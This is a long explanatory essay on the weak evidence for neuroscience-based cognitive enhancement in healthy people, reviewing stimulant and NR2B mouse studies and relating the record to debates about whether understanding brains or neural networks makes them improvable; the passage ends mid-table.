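# Why Neuroscience Has Produced Little Human Cognitive Enhancement

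## What counts as cognitive enhancement, and why its record matters to an argument about AI

Cognitive enhancement means raising a healthy person's mental performance above their normal level. People have tried to do it with drugs, weak electric currents through the scalp, computerised exercises and, long before any of these, schooling. Neuroscientists now know a great deal about how brain cells signal and how the connections between them change with experience, yet no drug, device or exercise built on that knowledge makes healthy people much smarter. *The Unknowns of Cognitive Enhancement* (Farah, 2015) says that "we know surprisingly little" about what the available methods enhance, for whom and with what risks.

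### Repair, wakefulness and enhancement

Writers disagree about the baseline for measuring enhancement. *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement*, a paper on the ethics of the drugs, sets out the main options and adopts the broadest. On that definition, any rise over a person's earlier level counts if it improves their chances of a good life, however badly the faculty worked before. Stricter definitions require a rise past some fixed mark, such as the average for the species. In *Cognitive Enhancement*, Bostrom and Sandberg define an enhancement as an improvement to some part of the mind that does not correct a specific, identifiable disorder, so an enhanced person need not be unusually clever. Giving iodine to a child whose diet lacks it is an enhancement on the broad definition and the treatment of a deficiency on the narrower ones.

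Bostrom and Sandberg also count improvements to "external" information processing, and they remark that computing has produced the most dramatic gains so far. That is surely right, but a phone full of notes makes its owner more capable without changing the owner's brain, so we learn nothing from it about what neuroscientists can do with their knowledge of brains. For that purpose, the useful sense of enhancement is the demanding one, in which a healthy, rested person performs above his or her own usual level.

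The definition includes the word "rested" because popular accounts of smart drugs confuse three effects that a single pill may have. The first is repairing a deficit. Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (Ritalin) and amphetamine (Adderall) for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, which impairs executive function, the ability to direct attention and switch between tasks as needed. Many people infer that these drugs must also sharpen executive function in everyone else, but Farah found that the evidence only weakly supports this. The second effect is restoring performance lost to fatigue. Modafinil, which promotes wakefulness, is best known for preserving alertness in people who have gone without sleep. Someone awake for thirty hours performs below their normal level, and modafinil recovers some of the loss. A trial in sleepless pilots could show a large benefit and still leave open whether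 rested pilots would gain anything. The third effect, a gain in rested, healthy people, is the only one that counts as enhancement in the demanding sense.

Greater motivation can also be mistaken for greater ability. Farah cites interviews in which students who took Adderall for schoolwork stressed its effects on mood and drive. A student who finds an essay absorbing will write more of it, and probably write it better, with no change in ability. That may be worth having, but higher output is not by itself evidence of higher ability.

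### Neurons, synapses and neuromodulators

The human brain contains roughly 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. Each neuron maintains a small voltage across its outer membrane. When incoming signals push the voltage past a threshold, a brief electrical pulse travels down the cell's output fibre to its synapses, the points of contact with other neurons. At most synapses, the pulse makes the sending cell release a chemical, the transmitter, which crosses a narrow gap and binds to receptors, proteins in the membrane of the receiving cell. Depending on the receptor, this makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. At many synapses, transporter proteins then carry the transmitter back into the sending cell, which ends the signal. Drugs can interfere at each of these steps. Some activate a receptor, some block it, and some block the transporters so that the transmitter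 stays in the gap longer.

Most fast signaling between neurons uses glutamate, which excites the receiving neuron, or GABA, which inhibits it. Small clusters of cells deep in the brain release neuromodulators, such as dopamine and noradrenaline, across wide regions, where they adjust how strongly whole populations of neurons respond to their other inputs. Neuromodulators therefore carry little of the content of a thought, but they affect how the circuits handling that content operate. Stimulants act mainly on neuromodulators. A drug taken as a pill reaches the entire brain, so it can change a setting that many circuits share, but it cannot target the few thousand synapses that hold a particular memory.

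Memories seem to depend on lasting changes in the strength of individual synapses. Terje Lømo, then a doctoral student in Oslo, first observed such a change in 1966, and he and Timothy Bliss published the first complete study of it in 1973, as The Scientist's *Controversy Surrounds Memory Mechanism* recounts. They worked on the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories of events. After a short burst of rapid stimulation to the fibres entering the hippocampus, the same test pulse produced a larger response than before, and the increase, called long-term potentiation (LTP), lasted for hours.

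Much LTP depends on one kind of glutamate receptor, the NMDA receptor. When the receiving neuron is at rest, a magnesium ion plugs the receptor's channel, so glutamate alone has almost no effect. If the neuron is already strongly active when the glutamate arrives, the change in voltage drives the magnesium out. The channel opens, calcium flows in, and the calcium sets off reactions that strengthen the synapse. The receptor responds to activity in both neurons at once, which is roughly what a mechanism for linking one experience with another would need to do. This also made the receptor an obvious target for people who hoped to improve memory.

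### How large is a gain, and a gain in what?

One trial counts words recalled, another milliseconds, another errors. To compare them, researchers convert each result to a standardised mean difference (SMD), the gap between the treated and untreated groups divided by the spread of individual scores:

SMD = (average of treated group − average of untreated group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far individuals typically fall from the average. Suppose people on a placebo recall an average of 10 words from a list, with a standard deviation of 3, and people on a drug recall 10.6. The standardized mean difference (SMD) is the 0.6-word gap divided by 3, or 0.2, which by convention is a small effect. If scores follow a bell curve, an SMD of 0.2 moves an average person from the 50th percentile of untreated people to about the 58th. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15,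 so the same SMD on an IQ test is 0.2 × 15 = 3 points. An SMD of 0.8, conventionally large, would move the average person to about the 79th percentile, a gain of 12 IQ points.

Small effects are hard to establish with the trials that researchers usually run. Farah notes that studies of enhancement rarely include more than 50 people. If 50 people are split into two groups of 25, chance alone will typically produce an SMD of about 0.28 between the groups, even if the drug does nothing. Such a trial has only about a one in ten chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2. A result also has to reach about 0.57 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so any significant benefit found in a trial this small would be almost three times the true effect or more. Trials that test each person both on and off the drug are better at detecting small effects, because they compare people with themselves.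 But most cognitive tests offer several reasonable measures of success, and researchers who can choose among them after seeing the results will report false positives too often. Pooling many trials in a meta-analysis reduces the noise, but the combined estimate will still be misleading if trials that found no benefit went unpublished.

The conversion to IQ points describes only the size of an effect. Someone who recalls 0.6 more words has not gained 3 points of intelligence, because that would require transfer, which is improvement on tasks the person did not practise. For example, someone might practise repeating back strings of digits, a test of working memory (holding and manipulating a few items in mind for some seconds). If they also became better at recalling strings of letters, a similar task, that would be near transfer. Doing better on logic puzzles or in a chemistry course would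 be far transfer.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and an IQ score estimates what the tests have in common. A test of digit recall indicates intelligence only because its scores normally rise and fall with scores on the other tests. Practice can break that link, because a person who learns to group digits into familiar dates will recall longer strings without reasoning any better. Similarly, a drug may shorten reaction times without improving reasoning. Good evidence of greater intelligence would therefore be a gain across several different, unpractised tests, and preferably in study or work as well. In Farah's account, research had not yet shown that laboratory effects lead to benefits in the world.

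### The complexity brake

The record of these attempts also bears on how knowledge of an intelligent system relates to the ability to improve it. In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review. The essay responded to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had forecast that by about 2045 machines would far exceed human intelligence and progress would accelerate until people could no longer follow it, a point he and others call the singularity.

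Allen and Greaves held that faster computers would not be enough, because someone would also have to write far more capable software. An outline by the research group AI Impacts, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), lists the three routes to such software that they considered: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way of duplicating brains, or a mind built from scratch. They expected all three to be slow. Duplication would still require understanding, since even a good scan of a brain would have to be completed with knowledge of how its parts behave. They also argued that brain science advances irregularly, and the discovery of LTP was one of their examples.

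Allen and Greaves also thought that understanding becomes harder to extend as it grows, which they called the complexity brake. In the central passage, reprinted in the economist Arnold Kling's blog post *The Complexity Brake*, they argued that as scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and must expand their theories in more complicated ways. A computer contains billions of identical transistors in regular arrays, they wrote, but evolution and the environment have individually refined every structure and circuit in the brain, so a closer look reveals more variation. Understanding the brain's structure is therefore "getting harder as we learn more". The post extends the idea to cancer and macroeconomics. One reader objected that the world had also seemed hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it, and another replied that Newton's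 work had exposed complexity nobody knew was there.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read the book whose title he was parodying. His substantive replies appear in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that quotes both essays at length. Allen and Greaves had said that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns was not a physical law and would work only until it stopped working. Kurzweil answered that the laws of thermodynamics also describe a predictable whole made of unpredictable parts. He granted that particular technologies reach their limits, as the vacuum tube did, but argued that research pressure then produces the next one.

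Kurzweil argued from the size of the genome that the brain's design must consist largely of repetition. If every circuit were unique, the design would take up hundreds of trillions of bytes, but he estimated that the genome holds it in only tens of millions. The brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections, or a million or more for each of those bytes. He described about a billion pattern-recognising units in the cortex, built to a common plan, and billions of repeated patterns in the cerebellum. He acknowledged that experience later adds a lot of information, but said the same is true of AI systems. He expected researchers to learn how each type of neuron works and how the functional modules connect, and to use that to guide their designs, rather than simulate a brain neuron by neuron without understanding it. He added that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into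 how the brain does similar things.

The dispute is about whether the variation Allen and Greaves described is essential detail or only variation on a repeated design. The answer could matter a great deal for enhancement. If the cortex repeats one basic unit a billion times, one well-chosen change to that unit might improve every copy. But if evolution and experience have tuned each circuit separately, a drug that affects them all alike will probably help some and disrupt others. AI Impacts judged that the essay offered too little evidence to settle how fast understanding would grow, and that settling it would require comparable measures of accomplishment in brain science and AI.

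### From understanding to improvement

The enhancement record is one such measure, though of something slightly different. Allen and Greaves claimed that understanding comes slowly, whereas the argument from enhancement is that even a good deal of understanding has not led to improvement. Neuroscientists partly understand the brain, but decades of applying that knowledge have produced almost nothing that makes healthy people smarter. So partial understanding of an intelligent system does not, in general, show how to improve it. Artificial neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units whose connection strengths are set by training, are also only partly understood by their builders. On this argument, looking inside them should not be expected to yield large gains in ability either.

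"Partial understanding" here means correct knowledge of some parts and causal links, without an account of how the whole produces its abilities. The neuroscientist David Marr's scheme separates what a system computes, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry it out. A cash register, the example used by He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) in recommending the scheme to people studying artificial networks, computes sums by adding the rightmost digits first and carrying, using gears or silicon. Knowing the parts does not automatically reveal the procedure. Biologists mapped every neuron and connection in the worm *C. elegans*, but the map was not enough to explain how the worm behaves. In people, studies of brain damage show which injuries disrupt the comprehension of language and which disrupt its expression, as Albright, Jessell and colleagues (2000) describe in *Neural Science*.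 This is causal knowledge, but it is still far from an account of how anyone understands a sentence.

Neuroscience's record on cognitive enhancement may be evidence that partly understanding an intelligent system does not yield ways to improve it. For it to count as such evidence, the record must be as poor as it looks, and the cause must be gaps in our understanding of the brain, rather than imprecise tools, slow trials or a brain that evolution has left little room to improve. What holds for brains must also hold for neural networks, which is a separate question.

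Some researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, have proposed judging understanding by whether it leads to improvement. They note that neuroscientists variously judge understanding by prediction, control or the simplicity of a description. In an engineering field, they suggest, the best measure is perhaps a greater ability to fix existing systems or train better ones. They warn that finding a causal link between a component and a behaviour does not guarantee that ability. A network may compensate when someone alters one of its parts, and different mechanisms can perform the same function, so a finding from one model or set of inputs may not hold for another.

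Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, turn the idea into a criterion for judging research. They call an insight actionable if it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability, such as better performance or safety. They grade work by how precisely it specifies the action and how strong the evidence is that the action helps. In their view, exploratory work can score low on both and still have value. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that claims about a network's insides should be predictive and falsifiable, and lists diagnosing and repairing known failures among their uses.

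The same grading works for neuroscience. The claim "LTP underlies memory, so this may lead to memory drugs" rates low on both counts, whereas a report that a named drug, at a stated dose, raised the test scores of rested volunteers in a large controlled trial would rate high on both. Treatment also differs from enhancement in having a model to copy. A doctor who treats a deficit can aim for the state that healthy brains are already in, but someone who wants to enhance a healthy brain needs to know which change to a working system would make it work better.

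## Stimulants: methylphenidate, amphetamine and modafinil

People who take a "smart drug" to study or work usually take methylphenidate, amphetamine or modafinil. Doctors prescribe amphetamine for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and for narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day. They prescribe modafinil for narcolepsy and some other sleep problems. Most trials of amphetamine use its more active form, dextroamphetamine.

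The original stimulants did not come from a theory of how thinking works. Researchers discovered in 1929 that amphetamine keeps people awake (Kay, Wheelock and colleagues, 2025, *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*), and soldiers used it in the Second World War. In 1937 Charles Bradley noticed that amphetamine seemed to help children with behavioural problems, and he guessed that it strengthened the brain regions that promote attention. Pharmacologists recognised dopamine as a transmitter only in the late 1950s, so the explanation of how amphetamine acts at the synapse came decades after people began using it.

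### From the synapse to the prefrontal cortex

Methylphenidate blocks the transporter that carries dopamine back into the sending cell and, more weakly, the one for noradrenaline. Both chemicals then act on their receptors for longer after each release, which amplifies signals the cells are already sending. Amphetamine does the same, and also interferes with the pump that packs dopamine into storage packets inside the cell, so more dopamine escapes into the synapse.

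Modafinil's mechanism is harder to identify. It weakly blocks the dopamine transporter and also affects the noradrenaline transporter. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) write in *Not so smart?* that it also raises glutamate in the thalamus and hippocampus and lowers GABA in the cortex and hypothalamus. It indirectly raises orexin, a transmitter that helps keep people awake. It is unclear which of these changes, if any, matter for thinking.

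The hope that such drugs would improve thought came largely from work on the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that people need for planning and working memory. Brozoski and colleagues removed dopamine from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys and tested their memory over a short delay. The monkeys did about as badly as monkeys without frontal lobes, according to Floresco (2013), in *Prefrontal dopamine and behavioral flexibility*. Later experiments in animals suggested that low doses of methylphenidate raise dopamine and noradrenaline more in the prefrontal cortex than elsewhere. Since working memory depends on prefrontal dopamine, it seemed reasonable to infer that a drug that raises it would improve working memory.

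The last step of the argument is weak. Brozoski's experiment on monkeys showed that too little dopamine is harmful, but it did not show what happens when an animal with a normal supply gets more.

### The inverted U

Zahrt and colleagues tested this in rats by infusing a drug that activates D1 dopamine receptors into the prefrontal cortex. The rats got worse at a maze task that required them to remember their previous choice. Together with the harm from too little dopamine, this result gave an inverted-U relation, in which performance peaks at a middle level of dopamine activity.

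A second experiment, by Floresco and Phillips, shows the relation more clearly. Rats found food in some arms of a maze, waited, and then had to find it in the arms that had been blocked the first time. After 30 minutes, untreated rats made few errors, and a drug that activates D1 receptors made treated rats perform worse. After 12 hours, untreated rats had forgotten a lot, and the same doses of the drug improved performance. Other measurements linked longer waits with weaker dopamine release, as the inverted U would require.

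A toy calculation with invented units shows what this would mean for people. Suppose a person's score is 100 − 2 × (dopamine level − 5)², which peaks at 100 when the level is 5, and a pill raises the level by 1. Ann starts at 3, and her score rises from 92 to 98. Ben starts at 5, and his score falls from 100 to 98. Carl starts at 7, and his score falls from 92 to 82. On average they lose 2 points. If all three had started one unit lower, their scores would have changed by +10, +2 and −6, for an average gain of 2.

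A trial in people like these would show a small average effect, even though the drug changed individual scores quite a lot. Ann and Carl have the same score before the pill, so a doctor could not use a test of ability to predict which of them it would help. Any change makes Ben worse, and anyone hoping to enhance a healthy brain has to worry that it is in the same position. Some writers see such trade-offs throughout the brain.

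In several human studies, methylphenidate improved working memory in people who started with poor scores and impaired it in people who started with good ones (Mihailov and Savulescu, *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, 2018). But one curve does not describe every function of the prefrontal cortex. When rats had to drop an old rule and learn a new one, blocking either D1 or D2 receptors impaired their performance, but extra stimulation of either type had no effect. Stimulating D4 receptors impaired performance, and blocking them improved it. Floresco therefore argues for a family of curves. A pill raises dopamine at all these receptors together, so it might help one component of thinking while hurting another. Nobody could predict the net effect on a task such as writing an essay from the receptors alone.

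### Pooled trials in rested adults

Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020) provide the fullest set of estimates in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* They pooled 47 studies of single doses in healthy adults who were not sleep-deprived, running a separate meta-analysis for each drug.

| Drug | Studies | Overall SMD (95% confidence interval) | Abilities with a significant gain |
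|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.21) | Updating of working memory, 0.28 |
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.32) | Recall, 0.43; sustained attention, 0.42; inhibitory control, 0.27 |
| Dextroamphetamine | 10 | 0.21 (−0.06 to 0.47) | None |

Updating means replacing old items in working memory with new ones, and inhibitory control means holding back an automatic response. An improvement equal to modafinil's overall SMD would move an average person only to about the 55th percentile.

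Roberts and colleagues estimate the same average effect for dextroamphetamine as for methylphenidate, but the ten dextroamphetamine studies disagree so much that the true average could be anything from slightly harmful to moderately helpful. Their conclusion that dextroamphetamine does not improve cognition, and that researchers can probably drop it, is therefore stronger than their figures support.

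The results across abilities fit the prefrontal theory poorly, since it most directly predicted better working memory. Methylphenidate had an SMD of 0.06 for updating and −0.14 for spatial working memory, the latter from only two studies. Dextroamphetamine's effects on both were close to zero. Modafinil improved updating, but that result was sensitive to removing single studies.

Methylphenidate's largest gain was in recall, based on four studies. An earlier meta-analysis by Ilieva and colleagues, which combined methylphenidate with amphetamine, found a similar benefit of 0.45 for delayed memory of events. Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020) also found better recall with methylphenidate in *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*. They gave each of 48 men a placebo on one day and methylphenidate, modafinil or caffeine on another. The 16 men in the methylphenidate group studied a list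 of 72 words, and a day later they remembered about 21 of them after the drug and 14 after the placebo. Despite this large difference, they showed no reliable gain in reasoning, working memory or speed. They also felt less tired on the drug, so some of the benefit may have come from being more awake while they studied. Modafinil had no significant effect on any test in this trial.

The pooled figures are more likely to be too high than too low. When a study tested several doses or levels of difficulty, Roberts and colleagues used the highest dose and the hardest version of the task, which they thought were most likely to show a benefit. They excluded 22 papers that lacked usable data, many of which reported no effect. They tested statistically for missing unfavourable studies and found no sign of them, but such a test can easily miss a modest bias.

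Two other reviews of modafinil assessed different things. *Modafinil for cognitive neuroenhancement in healthy non-sleep-deprived subjects* (Battleday and Brem, 2015) looked at how often studies reported a benefit. On simple tests, most studies reported better executive function, but only half reported better attention, learning or memory, and a few reported less creative thinking. On more complex tests, the benefits appeared consistently. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (Kredlow and colleagues, 2019) measured the size of the benefit. It pooled 19 placebo-controlled trials and found an effect of 0.10, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.15, and no significant difference between kinds of ability or between doses of 100 and 200 mg. These findings are compatible because a drug can improve performance fairly reliably but only very slightly.

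### Were the tests too easy?

Defenders of the drugs reasonably reply that these numbers may hide a real benefit. Psychologists designed many standard tests to detect impairment in patients, so a healthy student may get nearly everything right on a placebo. This leaves no room for a higher score on a drug, a problem known as a ceiling effect. Battleday and Brem raised the problem of using tests designed for ill people, and they found that modafinil did better on complex tests, which is what a ceiling effect would produce.

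The remedy is to give healthy people a hard task. Bowman and colleagues used the knapsack problem, in which each item has a weight and a value and the aim is to pack the most valuable set within a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 kg, and there is one 6 kg item worth $12 and two 5 kg items worth $9 each. The obvious method is to start with the item worth the most per kilogram, which is the 6 kg one, but then nothing else fits and the total is $12. The best answer is the two 5 kg items, worth $18 together. The experiment used 10 or 12 items, which makes good combinations much harder to see.

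Forty healthy people aged 18 to 35 visited the laboratory four times, at least a week apart. They took 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo, one at each visit, in random order and without knowing which was which. These doses are at the high end of medical practice. After 90 minutes they tried eight knapsack problems twice each, with up to four minutes per attempt. The display kept track of the weights and values, and they could submit an answer whenever they liked.

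Participants found the best answer about half the time, so there was plenty of room to improve. The drugs did not significantly change that proportion, but they slightly lowered the value of the knapsacks people submitted, by about a third of one per cent if value is a fraction of the best possible, as in the paper's graphs. People also worked harder. On methylphenidate they spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem and made six more moves (putting an item in or taking one out). On dextroamphetamine they spent 19 seconds longer and made seven more moves. The increases on modafinil were smaller and could be due to chance.

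Bowman and colleagues describe this as more effort of lower quality, because the average gain in value per move fell on all three drugs. Some of that fall comes simply from making more moves. If the knapsack starts empty, the average gain per move is the final value divided by the number of moves, because the gains and losses along the way add up to that value. Someone who reaches 95% of the best value in 20 moves averages 4.75% a move, while someone who takes 26 moves to reach the same value averages 3.65%, even if the extra moves were only sensible checks. The first full knapsack that people put together is stronger evidence that their thinking got worse, since it shared fewer items with the best answer when they were on a drug. That suggests a less systematic start, though the difference was small.

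The paper's most striking claim is that people with above-average productivity on the placebo tended to fall below average on a drug. The claim rests on correlations of −0.43 for methylphenidate, −0.55 for modafinil and −0.21 for dextroamphetamine. These come from a statistical model with one term for each person's average productivity and another for the drugs' impact on that person. Taken literally, the second term is a change from placebo, in which case a negative correlation does not show such a reversal.

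To see why, let P be a person's score on the placebo and D the score on the drug. A lucky day on the placebo raises P and lowers D − P by the same amount, so noise alone pushes the two in opposite directions. If placebo and drug scores have the same spread and a correlation of r, then

correlation of P with (D − P) = −√((1 − r) ÷ 2)

If the scores are pure noise, r is 0 and the formula gives −0.71. If r is 0.63, so that people who do well on the placebo mostly do well on the drug too, it gives −0.43, the figure for methylphenidate. The type of model Bowman and colleagues fitted can separate some of the noise from real differences between people. But even a real negative correlation would mean only that strong performers lost more than weak ones, and they might still have scored higher than the weak ones on the drug.

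Bowman and colleagues argue that this is not regression to the mean because people took the drugs in random order. Random order deals with practice and fatigue across the sessions, but it does not help if the same placebo score enters both sides of the comparison. However, individual responses to methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine were negatively correlated, which fits badly with a mere artefact because a shared placebo score should have pushed the correlation in a positive direction. It is odd that two drugs with such similar actions should have opposite effects on the same people, so the result needs replication.

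The same caution applies to human studies that rank people by their score without the drug and then report that the lowest scorers gained the most. The rat experiment avoids this problem because the researchers set the starting level themselves by making some animals wait longer.

### Chess

Chess also has no ceiling on performance if the opponent is strong enough. In *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (Franke and colleagues, 2017), 39 male players took modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo and played against a computer program matched to each player's strength. They had 15 minutes per game for all their moves. Across all 3,059 games, none of the drugs improved results.

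The headlines nevertheless reported an improvement. All three drugs made players think for longer, and more of them lost by running out of time. Scores on modafinil and methylphenidate were higher than on placebo when the researchers left out those losses, and also when they adjusted for game length. McClain (2017), in *Proven*, an article for chess players, reported gains of 15% for modafinil, 13% for methylphenidate and about 9% for caffeine. Mihailov and Savulescu put the improvement in average scores at 3 to 4 percentage points.

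Excluding the 183 games that players lost on time is a serious problem because the drugs affected which games those were. Players are more likely to run out of time when they are thinking hard about a bad position, so the exclusion may have removed games they were going to lose anyway, and more of them from the drug sessions. Klaus Lieb, one of the researchers, told McClain that the games had been too short and that others must repeat the result. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the drugs improve people's chess, but it is a reason to test them in slow chess.

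Franke and colleagues' explanation is similar to what happened in the knapsack study. They wrote that the drugs "do not enhance the quality of thinking and decision-making per time unit", but made players more able or more willing to keep thinking. Mihailov and Savulescu point out that these players were amateurs, who tend to move too quickly, and that professionals have already learned to take their time. Extra patience could still help a student with a free evening, but it could lower their marks in a timed exam.

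### An exam

Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025), in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, tested the drug for what students want from it, better exam results. Seventy-five healthy university students had 35 minutes to study four short texts on subjects such as Norse settlements and naval warfare. A day later they took a 60-question exam, with some questions on facts and others requiring inference. One group took 20 mg of methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and the third took only placebos.

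Average scores out of 72 were 37.8 with placebo, 39.4 with methylphenidate before studying and 40.9 with methylphenidate before the exam. The differences were not statistically significant, and Sambeth and colleagues concluded that the drug does not improve exam performance and that students should not bother with it.

But the trial had only about 25 people in each group, so an effect needed an SMD of around 0.8 to have an 80% chance of being detected. The trial would have missed an effect of 0.21, the pooled estimate for methylphenidate, about nine times in ten. The reported averages and standard errors imply that the group that took the drug before the exam scored 0.36 standard deviations above placebo (95% interval about −0.2 to 0.9). On the factual multiple-choice questions, both drug groups scored almost half a standard deviation above placebo, close to the pooled estimate for recall.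 On the multiple-choice inference questions, neither scored above placebo. This difference may be due to chance, but it is also what we would expect if the drug helped people remember facts without improving their reasoning.

The researchers also ran a Bayesian analysis, which favoured no effect. The result of such an analysis depends on the effect size assumed under the alternative hypothesis, and the scores are still compatible with a modest benefit, though they make a very large one unlikely. The trial also counts against the ceiling defence, since students on placebo got only a little over half the marks. No group took methylphenidate on both days, as a student might before a real exam.

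### Arousal and reward

If the drugs mainly make people keep going, the brain changes that matter may lie outside the systems that direct attention. Kay and colleagues looked for such changes in brain scans from a large American study of children aged 8 to 11. They had good data from 5,795 children, of whom 337 had taken a stimulant that morning. The scans recorded slow changes in brain activity while the children rested. Researchers call two regions functionally connected when their activity rises and falls together, and they group strongly connected regions into networks.

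The largest differences in the medicated children were in networks for movement and hearing, whose connections also vary with how awake a person is. The next largest were in networks that process how rewarding or important something seems. The two main attention networks and the frontoparietal network, which helps control thought, showed no significant differences. The sample was large enough to give a 95% chance of detecting small effects in those networks, with SMDs of 0.13 to 0.17.

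A survey of this kind cannot show that the drugs caused the differences, but some comparisons support that explanation. Seventy-six children who had a prescription but had not taken their medicine that day had connections like those of unmedicated children. The researchers also scanned five healthy adults on and off 40 mg of methylphenidate, for 165 to 210 minutes each, and saw a similar pattern of change.

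The brain differences linked with stimulants also resembled those linked with longer sleep, with a correlation of 0.58 across the brain. Among children who had not taken a stimulant, those who slept less had visibly different connections in the networks tied to wakefulness. This difference was absent among medicated children.

This is good evidence against the simple idea that stimulants work by strengthening the attention networks, but it doesn't show that they have no effect on those networks. The test compared each network with the rest of the brain, so it might have missed a modest change everywhere. Connectivity at rest is also an indirect measure of how well a circuit works, and only 109 medicated children had usable scans from a working-memory task. The rat experiments on prefrontal dopamine remain valid, but they concern a drug's effects in one region, and a pill affects many regions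 at once.

Kay and colleagues suggest that stimulants make dull work seem more worth doing, so people stay with it longer. That would explain the extra time on the knapsack problems and the slow chess, and it fits the interviews cited by Farah, in which students stressed mood and drive. It could also explain why users often think the drugs helped them more than their scores indicate.

The children's results at school fit this account, although parents reported both grades and hours of sleep, and the drugs were not randomly assigned. Children with ADHD who took a stimulant had better grades and cognitive test scores than those who did not. Among children who slept too little, those who took a stimulant had better grades, about equal to those of well-rested children who took none. Among children who slept enough and did not have ADHD, those who took a stimulant responded about a tenth of a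 second faster but had no better grades or test scores.

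## Memory genes: from mice that learn faster to drugs that failed in people

Neuroscientists worked out what the NMDA receptor does, predicted that a particular change to it would improve memory, and then made that change in mice, which learned faster. People had used amphetamine, by contrast, for decades before anyone could explain how it acts at the synapse. The NMDA work is the clearest case of knowledge of a mechanism leading to enhancement in an animal, and drug companies have since tried related ideas in people.

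### The NR2B subunit

An NMDA receptor opens only if glutamate is attached to it and the receiving neuron is strongly active. Glutamate stays attached for a short time after each release, so calcium can still flow in if the neuron becomes strongly active within that time. How long this window lasts depends on which parts make up the receptor.

Each receptor has four subunits, or component proteins. Two are copies of NR1, which every working receptor needs, and the other two are usually versions of NR2, mainly NR2A and NR2B in the adult forebrain. Glutamate stays bound longer to receptors with NR2B, so the channel stays open longer and more calcium can enter. As an invented example, suppose the window for detecting a coincidence lasts 50 milliseconds with NR2A and 150 with NR2B. If the receiving neuron fires 100 milliseconds after the glutamate arrives, only the receptor with NR2B will detect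 the coincidence.

Young animals have plenty of NR2B. As they mature, NR2B levels fall, NR2A levels rise, and LTP becomes harder to produce. Joe Tsien, then a neurobiologist at Princeton, suspected that this was why adults learn less easily than children. He told Leff, a reporter for BioWorld, that a 12-year-old who moves abroad can learn the language without an accent, but an 18-year-old will always have one. If a shorter window caused this decline in learning, extra NR2B in adults should reverse it.

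Researchers already had good evidence that memory needs the receptor. *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice* (Lee, 2014) recounts that a drug that blocks it impaired both LTP and spatial learning, as did deleting NR1 from one part of the hippocampus. But those experiments, like Brozoski's on monkeys without prefrontal dopamine, showed only that a deficit is harmful. Tsien's group then tested whether increasing the receptor's activity would improve memory.

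### The Doogie mice

Tang, Shimizu and colleagues (1999), in *Genetic enhancement of learning and memory in mice*, stated the prediction before the result. If the NMDA receptor acts as a graded switch for forming memories, they reasoned, then better detection of coincidences should produce better learning. They injected extra copies of the NR2B gene into mouse embryos. A control sequence attached to the gene confined its activity to the forebrain and delayed it until after birth, so that NR2B was plentiful in adults. The animals became known as "Doogie mice", after the teenage doctor in the television series *Doogie Howser, M.D.*

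The change had the expected effect on synapses. The current through the NMDA receptors was the same in both kinds of mice until they were 10 days old. By day 18 it had dropped in ordinary mice and was significantly higher in the transgenic ones, according to *Both Genetic and Environmental Changes Can Enhance Learning and Memory* (Flinn, 2016). Stimulating the synapses 10 to 100 times a second also produced more LTP in the transgenic mice.

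The researchers then tested the mice's memory. In the object test, a mouse explores two identical objects, and researchers later replace one with a new object. Mice like novelty, so a mouse that remembers the old object spends more time sniffing the new one. The transgenic mice still did this after three days, when ordinary mice had forgotten. In fear conditioning, a mouse receives a mild shock in a chamber while a tone plays. If it remembers, it freezes when it returns to the chamber or hears the tone somewhere else. The transgenic mice froze more than ordinary mice after an hour, a day and ten days. When the researchers repeatedly returned the mice to the chamber or played the tone without a shock, the transgenic mice also stopped freezing sooner, which suggests that they were learning better rather than becoming more fearful.

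The last test was the water maze, a pool of cloudy water with a platform hidden just below the surface. A mouse has to use landmarks around the room to find the platform. Leff reported that the transgenic mice learned its position in three sessions, while ordinary mice needed six.

These results confirmed the prediction, but a second study by the same laboratory in 2001 makes them harder to interpret. Laboratory mice usually live in bare cages. For two weeks, the researchers put some of the mice for three hours a day in a large box with toys, tunnels and a wheel, which they rearranged every two days. Afterwards the ordinary mice did as well as the transgenic ones on the fear tests, and the level of NR2B in their brains had risen by 250%. The box did not improve the transgenic mice's fear memory. The extra gene therefore improved fear memory about as much as time in a more interesting environment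 did. This is another example of the baseline problem, because part of what looked like enhancement may have only made up for the effects of living in a bare cage. Not all of it did, since the transgenic mice that had spent time in the box did better than every other group on the object test.

### Repetitions, and a different mechanism

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression*, repeated the experiment in rats. Tsien was one of the researchers. After a burst of stimulation, synaptic responses in the transgenic rats grew to 209% of their starting level, against 166% in ordinary rats. The transgenic rats also had better memory, but only within limits:

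| Test | Transgenic rats better | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|
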